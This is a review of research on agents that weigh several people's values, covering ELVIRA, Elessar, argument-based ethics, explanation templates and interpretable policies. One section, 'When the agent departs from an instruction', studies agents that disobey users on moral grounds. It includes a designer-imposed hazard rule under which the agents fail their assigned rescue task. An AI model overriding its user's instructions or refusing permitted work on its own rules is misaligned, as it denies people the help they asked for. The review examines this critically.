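ELVIRA adds up everyone's scores, so its recommendation stays the same if the users trade places. But it doesn't give everyone the same influence, which depends on the size of their scores.

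In this invented example, Alice prefers setting X and Bob prefers setting Y:

| | Setting X | Setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility × value score | 10 × 4 = 40 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Bob's utility × value score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Total | 50 | 60 |
| Total if all Alice's utilities double | 90 | 80 |

Doubling Alice's utilities changes the recommendation from Y to X, even though her values and her ranking of the settings stay the same. In general, multiplying all her utilities by c changes a setting's total to c × s(Alice) + s(Bob), where s is each person's original score. This also multiplies her contribution to the difference between any two settings' totals by c, so doubling her utilities doubles her influence.

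This could easily happen, because ELVIRA's utility formula adds up the closeness of every viewer. Alice's utilities may be twice as large as Bob's because a small audience would cut off more of her friends, or because she is closer to the people who can see the photo. If users rate closeness themselves, she may rate her friendships more generously.

Unequal influence can be fair. If Alice has twice as much at stake as Bob, perhaps her preferences should count double. But a long list of friends is poor evidence that a smaller audience would hurt her more than a larger one would hurt Bob.

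A designer could rescale the scores so that each person's best setting gets 1 and their worst gets 0, but then someone who barely cares would count as much as someone whose job is at risk. The agent could instead multiply people's scores together. In the example, Y would win by 800 to 400, and doubling Alice's scores would double both products and leave Y ahead. But this works only if everyone's scores are positive.

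Even if people's scores are comparable, adding them lets a large gain for one person outweigh a serious loss for another. A setting that scores 100 for Alice and −40 for Bob, a total of 60, would rank above one that scores 25 for each, a total of 50.

### Limiting the worst loss

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent that tries to avoid such outcomes. Its design draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The agent decides who can see its user's location, which can also reveal where the user's companions are.

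In their example, Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he's away from home. He meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank would enjoy sharing his location publicly, but Harold values privacy and has forbidden Frank to share Harold's location publicly. The agent considers four values for each of them: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. For each value, it calculates a loss,

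loss = weight × (best score − actual score) / (best score − worst score),

where the best and worst scores are those among the available options. If all the options score the same on a value, the loss is 0. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4. It gets its best score if only Grace learns the location and its worst score otherwise, so the loss is 0 or 4.

For each option, the agent calculates the total loss and the largest single loss. It rescales each figure so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then averages the two and chooses the option with the lowest average.

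| Who can see the location | Total loss | Largest single loss | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Elessar shares the location only with Grace. An agent that considered only the total would share it with everyone, though this would be worse for Harold. The choice depends on the weight k that the total has in the final score, where lower is better. Sharing with everyone scores 1 − k and sharing only with Grace scores k/3, so the agent would share with everyone if k were more than 0.75.

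Elessar also measures the largest loss on a single value rather than adding up each person's losses. If only Grace learns the location, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, a total of 5. Harold never loses more than 4. A rule that minimised the largest total loss to any one person would therefore reject the Grace-only option and override Harold's wish for privacy. Elessar protects Harold because his loss falls on one value while Frank's is spread over three. This may be the right result, but it is not quite the same as protecting the worst-off person.

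Dividing by the range solves one of ELVIRA's problems, since doubling all of Frank's scores for pleasure would change nothing. But users can still gain influence by claiming higher weights. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones.

In a survey, 58 university students said who should see their location in various situations, such as hiking at night or visiting a drug rehabilitation centre. A simulation based on their answers compared Elessar with three simpler strategies in a society of 580 users with mixed attitudes to privacy. Higher numbers are better.

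| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience in an interaction, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 |
| Most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 |
| User's own preference | 1.226 | −1.138 |
| Most restrictive preference | 1.065 | −1.554 |

Elessar roughly halved the worst losses compared with following the user alone, without lowering the average. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, following the most common preference gave a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar still had the better worst case. The most restrictive strategy did badly on both measures, probably because people sometimes want others to know where they are. One respondent, for example, would share their location with everyone if stuck in a hurricane.

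The comparison favours Elessar on the worst case because its rule is partly designed to limit large losses. The researchers also chose the numerical utilities themselves to reflect the students' answers, so the results don't show how satisfied real users would be.

### Settling the conflict by argument

In Liao and colleagues' design, each stakeholder supplies norms, which are rules about what someone should or shouldn't do, and the system builds arguments from them instead of adding up people's scores. Stakeholders can follow different ethical theories, since the system needs only their norms and the values behind them.

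Their example is a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The arguments are as follows:

- The parents argue that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, that the home should tell them about it, and that it should then leave the police out. Their values are health, responsibility and autonomy.
- The law provides an argument for alerting the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally. Its values are health and legality.
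- The manufacturer argues against alerting the police, because it wants to do good to its customers and protect their privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal behaviour.
- An observation indicates that the smoking was recreational.

The system first works out which arguments conflict. The observation defeats the teenager's argument, which had challenged the legal one. The legal argument conflicts with those of the parents and the manufacturer, so the system looks for the largest consistent sets of arguments that counter every objection. It finds two, both containing the observation. One adds the legal argument, and the other adds the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer.

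The system chooses between them using a ranking of values. Liao and colleagues assume the order, from highest to lowest, is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under one rule for comparing sets of values, the first set is at least as good as the second if, for every value in the second, the first has one that ranks at least as high. Nothing outranks legality, so the legal side wins and the home alerts the police. Under another rule, the two sides tie because both include health, the lowest value.

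The ranking therefore decides the case. If it put autonomy first, the first rule would favour the parents and the home would not involve the police. Argument removed the claim about medical use, but it couldn't resolve the disagreement over autonomy and the law. Ajmeri and colleagues describe an ethical decision in this design as one that everyone agrees on, but the parents in the example don't agree to involve the police. Liao and colleagues recognise that the ranking may also need to be argued over. They also worry that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

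*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version that postpones the question of whose view takes priority. If the stakeholders' arguments don't settle a dilemma, the advisor first combines their norms, since their joint expertise may resolve it. If that fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context. Combining norms could help when people disagree because each knows only part of the relevant rules, but when they understand each other and still disagree, someone has to write the rules of precedence.

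Alcaraz adds practical objections. Building and comparing the arguments takes a lot of computation, and stakeholders may be reluctant to disclose theirs. The system also picks an action in advance without adapting to its consequences, which can make it short-sighted. Alcaraz's own design uses an adjusted version of Jiminy to judge the behaviour of an agent that learns by trial and error, so that the agent can take later consequences into account.

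### One society, several value systems

All these methods combine people's values into one decision. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts people into groups and learns separate weights for each group. It again assumes that everyone understands each value in much the same way.

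In their program, each person compares pairs of action sequences, first on each value and then overall. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best match their overall choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members better, and repeats the process. It also learns how to act for each group, and people compare the behaviour it produces along the way. The aim is to match people's choices closely without creating groups that barely differ.

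The researchers tested it on simulated people in two settings. In one, 15 firefighters had five ways of weighing professionalism against saving lives. In the other, 28 drivers had 14 ways of weighing achievement, safety and comfort.

| Setting | Groups found | Choices matched | Choices matched by an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Drivers | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 89.0% |

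The program was less successful at finding the best behaviour for each group. In the firefighter setting, fewer than half of the groups' weights led to a policy on the true Pareto front, though the policies were usually close to it. Two groups with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same policy.

This approach works well when each person can have their own agent. A cautious driver and a hurried one don't need to agree, because each can use a car that suits their group. But Alice, Bob and Charlie share one photo, so knowing that they belong to different groups doesn't resolve their conflict. Grouping also works less well for people with unusual values. With 14 kinds of driver and at most six groups, some drivers get weights that don't quite match their values, and the agent could serve a few of them badly even though the average match is 90.8%. Kim and colleagues' objection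 applies here too, since a group may share values that are wrong.

### When the agent departs from an instruction

An agent could also decide that an instruction is morally inadequate. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five designs in a simulated search and rescue. A user tells the agent to save one person, John, but on the way it may find others who need help. The agent must pick up each person before a deadline, its vehicle holds two people, and a moral rule forbids entering hazard zones.

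The designs differ in when they depart from the instruction. The most elaborate one makes a detour to help someone else only if the detour is permissible, improves the expected outcome, and still lets the agent reach John in time. All five designs were run on the same 1,000 random maps. In one version of the test, entering a hazard zone broke the rule but didn't slow the agent down.

| Design | Assigned person rescued |
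|---|---|
| Follows the instruction and nothing else | 100% |
| Also helps others | 63.3% |
| Follows the instruction but avoids hazard zones | 81.1% |
| Helps others and avoids hazard zones | 50.7% |
| Does both, but only helps others if it can still save the assigned person | 81.1% |

The last design, which included the check on the original task, saved the assigned person far more often than the design without it. It also rescued more people overall, averaging 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36. So keeping a commitment to the user didn't have to mean saving fewer people overall. Alice's agent could use a similar check, for example by accepting Bob's request to blur his face if the friends she most wants to reach can still see the photo.

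The hazard rule is harder to defend. When entering a hazard zone carried no time penalty, it had no harmful effect in the simulation, yet agents that refused to do so failed to save the assigned person in almost one case in five. Hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the map, so many of these people were probably inside one. The rule became useful when each step into a hazard zone added five units of time. The agent that avoided hazards as well as following instructions then saved the assigned person in 81.3% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the agent that only followed instructions.

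An agent that disobeys on moral grounds is therefore only as good as the morality its designer gave it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote the hazard rule and the formula for judging outcomes, and neither the user nor the people awaiting rescue had any say in them. There may be no time to ask in an emergency, but a photo can usually wait, so Alice's agent could tell her why it objects and let her respond before it changes anything.

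## How can an agent explain a choice that rests on values?

An agent can explain such a choice if it decides by arguing for and against each option and records the arguments. EXPRI and ELVIRA both work this way. When Alice asks why her agent didn't recommend the setting she wanted, the agent can give the objections that ruled it out. In user studies, people were more satisfied with ELVIRA's explanations than with recommendations that came without reasons. It is less clear whether the explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation.

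### An argument for an action

Both agents use an argument scheme, which is a template for one kind of argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, who study how computers can reason by argument, designed this one for arguments about what to do. In outline, it runs:

In the current circumstances, I should perform this action, which will lead to new circumstances, achieve my goal and promote my values.

The scheme has separate slots for goals and values. Alice's goal might be to settle the disagreement over the photo, and the value she promotes by settling it might be openness to change. Several settings could achieve the same goal while promoting different values, so the separate slots let the agent tell her whether the goal or the value decided its choice.

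An argument of this form gives a reason to act that stands unless someone raises a successful objection. The scheme therefore comes with critical questions, each pointing to a possible objection. EXPRI's designers draw on a list of 17. Some concern the facts, such as whether the circumstances are as the agent believes. Others concern whether a different action would achieve the same goal, whether the action would demote a value as a side effect, or whether the other people involved would play their part.

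Before it argues, the agent lists every possible outcome. In EXPRI's example, Alice's agent can offer any of four settings, and Bob's and Charlie's agents can each accept or reject the offer, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In 12 of these, at least one agent rejects the offer and the conflict continues, so Alice's agent sets them aside. For each of the other four, it notes the total score and which values the setting promotes or demotes.

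The agent also needs beliefs about the other agents. EXPRI and ELVIRA assume that all the agents describe the situation the same way, so none of them disputes the facts. They also assume that a co-owner will accept a setting that gives them their highest score or gives the group its highest total. Alice's agent then builds an argument for each setting and tests it with the critical questions.

### Testing the arguments on the photo

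The argument for Alice's own setting is that it would end the conflict and promote self-enhancement and conservation, her second and third values. EXPRI considers these objections, among others:

- Another setting would give a better score. This objection succeeds.
- The setting demotes self-transcendence. This fails, because Alice ranks self-transcendence last and the setting promotes two values that she cares about more.
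- The setting demotes openness to change. This succeeds, because openness to change is her most important value.
- Bob's and Charlie's agents would reject the setting. This succeeds too.

The argument for the compromise also faces objections. One is that the compromise demotes self-enhancement. The agent dismisses this because the compromise promotes openness to change, which Alice ranks even higher. Another is that other settings would end the conflict just as well. But the agent has already defeated the arguments for all the other settings, so only the argument for the compromise survives.

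The objections about values use only Alice's ranking of her values, not the designers' weights, so they are easier for her to check. She can judge whether openness to change matters most to her, but she cannot judge whether the compromise deserves a total of 123.

ELVIRA reduces the list to three critical questions and recommends a setting only if the answer to each is no. Its version of the example changes some of the friends' preferences and the table of values, so the totals differ.

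| Critical question | Alice's own setting (total −35) | The compromise (total 31.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Would another setting give a higher total score? | Yes, every other setting would | No |
| Would another setting with at least the same total agree better with everyone's values? | Yes | No |
| Would any co-owner reject it? | Yes, Bob and Charlie both would | No |

The questions give ELVIRA a list of reasons against each setting it rejected, without changing which setting it picks. When Alice asks "Why not my choice?", ELVIRA can look up the column for her setting and report each question answered yes.

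The answer about co-owners is the least informative because it follows from the scores, not from anything the co-owners did. In EXPRI's example, Alice's agent concludes that Bob's agent would reject the setting Bob asked for, because the compromise gives Bob a higher score. It expects Charlie's agent to reject Charlie's setting for the same reason. If Alice asked why they couldn't use Bob's setting, her agent could reply, without anyone having asked Bob, that he would turn it down.

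Alice's agent can also say less about Bob's reasons than about Alice's. In EXPRI, each agent knows only its own user's ranking of values, and the co-owners' agents send Alice's agent only overall scores. This protects Bob's privacy, but Alice's agent can then report that he would object, but not which of his values is at stake. ELVIRA's question about everyone's values requires Alice's agent to know the others' value scores as well, which takes away some of their privacy.

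### From objections to sentences

Most people would still not want to read a list of objections. The EXPRI paper illustrates how an agent might present them in conversation, although EXPRI itself had no way to hold one. The agent recommends the compromise and reminds Alice that openness to change is her most important value. When she asks why she shouldn't offer her own setting, it replies that she could get a better score, that her setting would demote openness to change, and that Bob and Charlie would probably refuse. Each of these reasons is one of the successful objections.

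ELVIRA can't hold a conversation either, but it can write a short explanation by filling in a template. Its designers wrote two. Both begin with a description of the conflict that states what each person wanted, so that Alice can check whether the agent has understood the situation. They then justify the recommendation in different ways:

- The general explanation lists the benefits of the recommended setting. In the example, it tells Alice that everyone would compromise equally, that everyone's privacy would be safe and that she would get her way.
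- The contrastive explanation compares the recommended setting with the one Alice wanted. It tells her that her own setting could have negative consequences for the others and wouldn't make them happy, and it reminds her that she had said she didn't mind sharing with fewer people.

Both templates use plain phrases instead of the names of Schwartz's values. Self-transcendence becomes "make others happy", for example, which Alice is more likely to understand. But a fixed phrase doesn't suit every case. The general explanation uses "get your way", although the compromise reaches fewer people than Alice asked for, because the compromise counts as promoting self-enhancement and that is the standard phrase for that value.

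The contrastive template also relies on the assumption that Alice wants to compare the recommendation with her own setting. This seems reasonable, but she might be more curious about Charlie's setting or about blurring Bob's face. ELVIRA's designers point out that the agent already has the information to answer such questions, and they leave a version that can discuss them to future work.

### Do people want these explanations?

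ELVIRA's designers tested the templates on 64 people recruited online. Each participant filled in the values questionnaire and then looked at three photos of varying sensitivity, showing colleagues, friends or relatives. For each photo, participants imagined being one of the people in it and said whether they would share it with nobody, common friends, friends of friends or everyone. The software then made up preferences for two other people in the photo to create a conflict.

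Participants saw the recommended setting with a general explanation, with a contrastive explanation and with no explanation, in random order. The version without an explanation still described the conflict and presented the recommendation as the best compromise, but gave no reasons. Participants rated each version on eight questions, from −2 to 2.

Across the 192 conflicts, both explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation on every question. This partly reflects how the study measured satisfaction. Participants rated, among other statements, that the explanation gave complete information about how the tool works, and a text without reasons could hardly score well on that. The study shows that people noticed and liked the extra information. It doesn't show that they understood the recommendation better, because the ratings measure how people felt about the text, not what they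 learned from it.

The two explanations did equally well overall. The designers then separated the 71 conflicts in which the agent recommended what the participant wanted from the 121 in which it didn't. Participants tended to prefer the general explanation in the first group and the contrastive one in the second. This makes sense, since it was only in the second group that participants had a reason to ask why the agent didn't recommend what they wanted.

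The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. The two explanations differed significantly on only one of the eight questions, and only when the recommendation matched the participant's choice (p = 0.034). When it didn't match, the difference on that question fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Eight questions in two groups make 16 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. The designers nonetheless built the pattern into ELVIRA, which now gives a general explanation when users get their own choice and usually a contrastive one when they don't.

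### Do the explanations make recommendations more acceptable?

A second study compared the finished agent, ELVIRA, with the utility-only, values-only and Facebook models from the simulations. The designers recruited 470 people and analysed data from the 335 who passed an attention check. The software had randomly assigned 85 of them to ELVIRA, 82 to the utility-only model, 85 to the values-only model and 83 to the Facebook model.

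Each participant judged six conflicts. They said how likely they were to accept the recommendation and how likely they thought the other people in the photo were to accept it. ELVIRA did better than two of the models, with the following effect sizes.

| ELVIRA compared with | Participant's own acceptance | Expected acceptance by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-only model | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Uploader's preference | 0.25 | 0.30 |
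| Values-only model | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These effects are small compared with ELVIRA's much larger advantage in value scores over the same two models in the simulations on Facebook networks. The settings of the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large improvement in value scores may increase acceptance only a little, perhaps because people consider many things that the scores leave out, such as what the photo shows.

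The designers also looked for groups of people who accepted ELVIRA's recommendations more readily than the values-only model's. They found this among participants over 40 and among those who had been through a conflict as a co-owner, and concluded that ELVIRA suits a wider range of users. But they divided the sample in many ways, some of which will produce a difference by chance, and they counted some differences that reached only p < 0.1. These results are better treated as hypotheses to test in another study.

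ELVIRA's clearest success was in user satisfaction. It was the only model with a positive average on all eight satisfaction questions, and its significant differences from the other models had effect sizes of at least 0.31. It did especially well on questions about whether people could tell how the tool worked and when to trust it.

However, only ELVIRA's group received a tailored explanation. The utility-only and values-only groups learned that there was a conflict and what the agent recommended, while the Facebook group learned only which audience the uploader had chosen. People may have preferred ELVIRA's output because of its text, its choice of settings or both, and the study can't separate these possibilities.

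The same problem affects the results on acceptance. Participants accepted ELVIRA's recommendations and the values-only model's about equally, although only ELVIRA's came with reasons. If the reasons made participants more accepting, ELVIRA's settings might have been accepted less than the values-only model's had they been shown without reasons. If the reasons had no effect, taking utility into account doesn't seem to have increased acceptance much either.

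The groups also differed in that only the ELVIRA and values-only participants filled in the values questionnaire. If they did so before judging the conflicts, questions about how much they resembled someone who helps other people may have made them more accommodating. ELVIRA's advantage in acceptance appeared only over the two groups that were not given the questionnaire.

A better test would give everyone the questionnaire and show an explanation to half of each group. This would require eight groups instead of four, but it would show how much the choice of setting and the explanation each contribute.

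In their written comments, participants who used ELVIRA mentioned fairness and respecting the others' wishes more often, while those who used the other models wondered more often whether the people in the photo had consented. The designers took this as a sign that ELVIRA encourages users to think of others. But the difference may have arisen because ELVIRA's text told people what each co-owner wanted, which the other models' texts apparently did not. If so, a designer could get some of the benefit by adding one sentence stating those wishes, without any reasoning about values. The analysis was exploratory, so it can't establish which explanation is correct.

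### Explaining by goals, beliefs and preferences

ELVIRA explains a single choice among a few settings. An agent that carries out a plan needs to explain individual steps, many of which make sense only as part of the plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how such an agent could do this. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent chooses among ready-made plans according to what it wants and believes.

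The method builds on research finding that people explain their own actions by mentioning what they wanted, what they believed and what they valued more than something else. Winikoff and several co-authors had already used these three kinds of reason to answer "Why did you do X?" The new method also answers "Why did you do X instead of Y?"

In the example, an agent wants coffee and can get it in three ways. The kitchen has free coffee of low quality, but the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has decent free coffee in her office, but she has to be there. A shop sells good coffee at a high price. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets its coffee there. If someone asks why it fetched its card, the full answer has six parts:

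- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It would rather use its own card than a colleague's.
- It would rather have kitchen coffee than shop coffee.

Most of this is irrelevant if the person wants to know why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card. To find the relevant parts, the method arranges the agent's goals and actions in a tree and looks for the point where the two actions branch. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so the wish for kitchen coffee can't explain the choice between them. Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee affect an earlier choice, so the method drops them as well. The two remaining parts are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using its own to using a colleague's.

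People often ask "why?" with an alternative in mind that they don't mention. When they do, the method finds every other action the agent could have taken at that point and keeps each reason that helps rule out at least one of them. The answer is longer than for a question that names the alternative, but it can still leave out parts of the full answer. ELVIRA handles the same problem by assuming that the alternative is the user's preferred setting.

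A preference for one card over another doesn't show whether the agent wanted to avoid bothering a colleague or merely to save time, so it is not yet a moral reason. Winikoff notes that a designer can add each option's effects on underlying values to the tree, so that the agent can explain why it preferred one option. ELVIRA starts from such values but has no plan to explain, so the two designs could complement each other.

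In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive questions made the explanations significantly shorter. A study with people found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and that these answers increased their trust, sense of understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations people responded worse to a full explanation than to no explanation.

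This is hard to reconcile with ELVIRA's first study, where participants rated any explanation above none. One difference is that ELVIRA's participants saw all three texts for the same conflict and rated them by answering questions about explanations, which probably drew attention to the text that lacked one. Another is that both of ELVIRA's templates select a few points from a longer record. Winikoff's finding suggests that an agent that showed Alice every objection it had considered might do worse than one that gave no explanation.

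### Explaining by moral duties

The reasons discussed so far come from the preferences of the user or the agent. A robot that looks after an elderly person may need to appeal to moral duties instead. One such robot could already rank its actions by a moral principle, but it couldn't explain the ranking. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, used arguments to explain its decisions.

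Suppose the robot has reminded a patient to take a medicine and the patient has refused. The robot's options include going to charge its battery and warning the patient that it will notify an overseer. It scores each action on seven duties, giving a positive number if the action fulfils the duty and a negative number if the action violates it. Charging and warning both score 0 on the three duties not shown here.

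| Duty | Warn the patient | Charge the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | −1 |
| Respect the patient's autonomy | −1 | 0 |
| Stay ready for work | 0 | 1 |

The robot compares actions using ten rules that a program derived from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. One rule favours an action that is at least 1 point better at minimising harm, as long as it isn't too much worse on certain other duties. For example, it may be up to 2 points worse at doing good. There is no limit on how much worse it may be on autonomy or readiness. Warning beats charging by 2 points on minimising harm and is no worse at doing good, so the rule favours warning.

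In the argument version, each action that fulfils at least one duty has an argument in its favour. An argument for one action defeats an argument for another if a rule ranks the first action above the second. Nothing defeats the argument for warning, so the robot warns the patient. If someone asks why it didn't charge its battery, it can cite the rule and the duties on which the two actions differ. It can say that preventing harm mattered more than staying ready for work, even though warning the patient somewhat reduced their autonomy. It leaves out the duty to do good because both actions violate that duty equally.

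Liao and colleagues proved that the actions that survive the argument are exactly those the robot's original ranking could put first. The arguments therefore explain the robot's decisions without changing them, as ELVIRA's critical questions do. The work consists of proofs and examples, so it doesn't show whether patients or carers would find the explanations helpful.

This approach can also explain what the robot believed, which EXPRI and ELVIRA leave out by assuming everyone agrees on the facts. In one example, the robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged. The robot also knows that the battery is faulty, which undermines the argument for trusting the report of a full charge. It can therefore explain why it concludes that the battery is low.

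The robot's explanation goes no further than the rule. If the patient asks why preventing harm should matter more than autonomy, the robot can't yet cite the cases from which the program learned the rule, though Liao and colleagues hope to add this. Even then, the answer would describe what ethicists thought about similar cases. Alice can reject an explanation from ELVIRA by saying that the agent has misjudged her values, but a patient who fully understands the robot's reasons and disagrees with the ethicists has no say in those reasons.

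### Choosing reasons to suit the listener

An explanation can reveal things that the person it concerns would rather keep private. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) presents Exanna, an agent that decides which reasons to share. In the paper's example, Bella goes to the office without a mask because there is no risk of infection there and because masks give her eczema. If she is talking to a colleague who also cares about health, she can give the first reason and keep her skin condition private.

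Exanna learns rules that link circumstances to actions, such as not wearing a mask with colleagues when there is no risk. After choosing an action, it collects the circumstances that the relevant rules mention. It then removes any private circumstances unrelated to the values of the agent or the listener. The remaining circumstances form the rationale, the set of reasons that it gives.

The listener takes the disclosed facts as true, works out what it would do in the same position, and accepts the rationale if it would have made the same choice. This tests agreement more than understanding, and Tzeng and colleagues say they don't model whether the listener comprehends the reasons.

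The researchers tested Exanna in a simulated pandemic with 200 agents, half of which cared only about health and half only about freedom. The agents met at home, at work, at parties, in a park and in a hospital, where they decided whether to wear masks and gave each other reasons. The researchers compared Exanna with agents that shared everything they knew and with agents that shared all the circumstances in their rules. They ran each simulation ten times.

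| Measure | Share everything | Share full rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Exanna withheld a quarter of the private information and still persuaded slightly more listeners. The difference in acceptance is statistically significant but only two percentage points, so the safest conclusion is that withholding this information did no harm. The paper reports identical effect sizes for acceptance and social experience, which looks like an error, so the averages are a better guide.

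Social experience combines an agent's own payoff with the reactions of others. Exanna's advantage here may owe as much to changed behaviour as to better reasons. Its agents at first met more disapproval than the others, then learned to give up their own goals more often. In the office, for example, a norm emerged in which agents who preferred not to wear a mask wore one with colleagues. Tzeng and colleagues count this flexibility as a benefit. It may well benefit the group, but it also means that some agents did less of what they wanted.

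Selecting reasons is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. Every agent knows the type of agent it is dealing with, and therefore what that agent values. Each agent cares about only one value, and the designers decided in advance which facts belong to which value. In practice, Alice's agent would have to learn or guess what Bob cares about before it could choose reasons for him, and asking would reduce the privacy it was meant to protect.

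Even so, the idea addresses a weakness in ELVIRA, whose explanations reveal to each person what all the others wanted. If Charlie prefers a small audience because he fears for his job, Alice's agent could tell Bob that the setting protects everyone's privacy, without mentioning Charlie's wishes. But a reason chosen to suit the listener may not be the one that mattered most in the decision.

### When nobody has written the priorities down

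Unlike these agents, many agents that learn from experience have no explicit values, duties or preferences to refer to, so an observer has to infer their priorities from what they do. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) outlines how this might work for a self-driving car that begins to change lanes, then brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. A useful explanation would be that the car had two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and put safety first when it could no longer achieve both.

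An existing method starts from recordings of the car's behaviour and a list of its possible goals. For each goal, it estimates how likely the car is to achieve it from a given situation by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions and events that lead there. A high probability counts as evidence that the car intends to achieve that goal. But the probability depends on the traffic as well as on what the car tries to do. If a car completes a lane change only 30% of the time, it may rarely attempt one, or it may attempt one often but be blocked by other cars.

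Montese proposes comparing this figure with the highest probability the car could reach if it chose every action to bring about the lane change. If that maximum is also 30%, the car is doing all it can to change lanes. If it is 90%, the car is probably giving priority to something else. The work is in progress, and the later steps, such as working out which aims conflict and which help each other, are only planned.

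The method needs someone to list the possible aims first, so it could miss a priority nobody thought of. Montese also doubts how far it will extend to agents that contain language models. She argues that because these models learn to predict text, the link between their inputs and outputs may be too unreliable to support explanations in terms of purposes. She leaves open whether a reliable explanation is always possible.

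## What does an agent give up to be explainable?

Making an agent explainable can have four drawbacks. The agent may perform worse because its policy has to be simple enough to read, or it may choose a less efficient plan because that is the one people expect. Its explanations also take up the user's attention and can reveal what other people wanted. None of these drawbacks is inevitable, and the loss of performance is often smaller than designers assume.

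### Must a readable policy perform worse?

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. Some believe it would be less accurate but never test that belief, and some organisations want to keep their models secret.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start, instead of opaque models explained afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) agrees and finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. One plausible reason is that people who can follow a model can also find and correct its mistakes. The 2021 paper does grant that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy, so a designer needs to know how small a model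 must be for its users to read it.

These arguments mostly concern predictions. An agent that acts over many steps has a whole policy to explain, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give an example of one that a person can read. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb out. The policy calculates a score for each action from the car's position x and velocity v:

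- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, x is about −0.5. If the car is rolling right at a speed of 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If it is rolling left at the same speed, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which helps it climb higher.

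Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks that had already learned various tasks. The policies included linear formulas like these, decision trees (series of yes-or-no questions) and very small neural networks. The researchers rewrote each policy as plain step-by-step code and used two measurements in place of human judgments of readability. The time the code took to choose an action stood in for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the code's length stood in for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees chose actions quickly because each decision follows only one branch, but a tree could be longer than a network with a similar number of parameters.

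The results varied by task. LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft landing, HalfCheetah a running robot, and Pong and Seaquest are video games.

| Task | Numbers describing each situation | Score that counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | A small neural network gave the best balance of score and readability |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some fairly readable policies succeeded |
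| Pong | 20 | 14 | A tree gave the best balance |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | None of the simple policies succeeded |

On LunarLander, simplifying the policy lowered the score only past a certain point. On Pong, only the simpler policies succeeded, perhaps because simpler policies work better in new situations. Across the robot tasks and video games, though, the simple policies did worse on average than the networks they imitated. They almost always matched the networks on easier control tasks, such as the car in the valley.

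A readable policy also needs readable inputs. For the video games, the researchers used software that turned the screen into a list of objects, because nobody could follow a tree that tested individual pixels. Alice's agent would have the same problem if it had to consider what her photo shows. It could follow a readable rule about photos of children, but it would probably need an opaque network to recognise a child.

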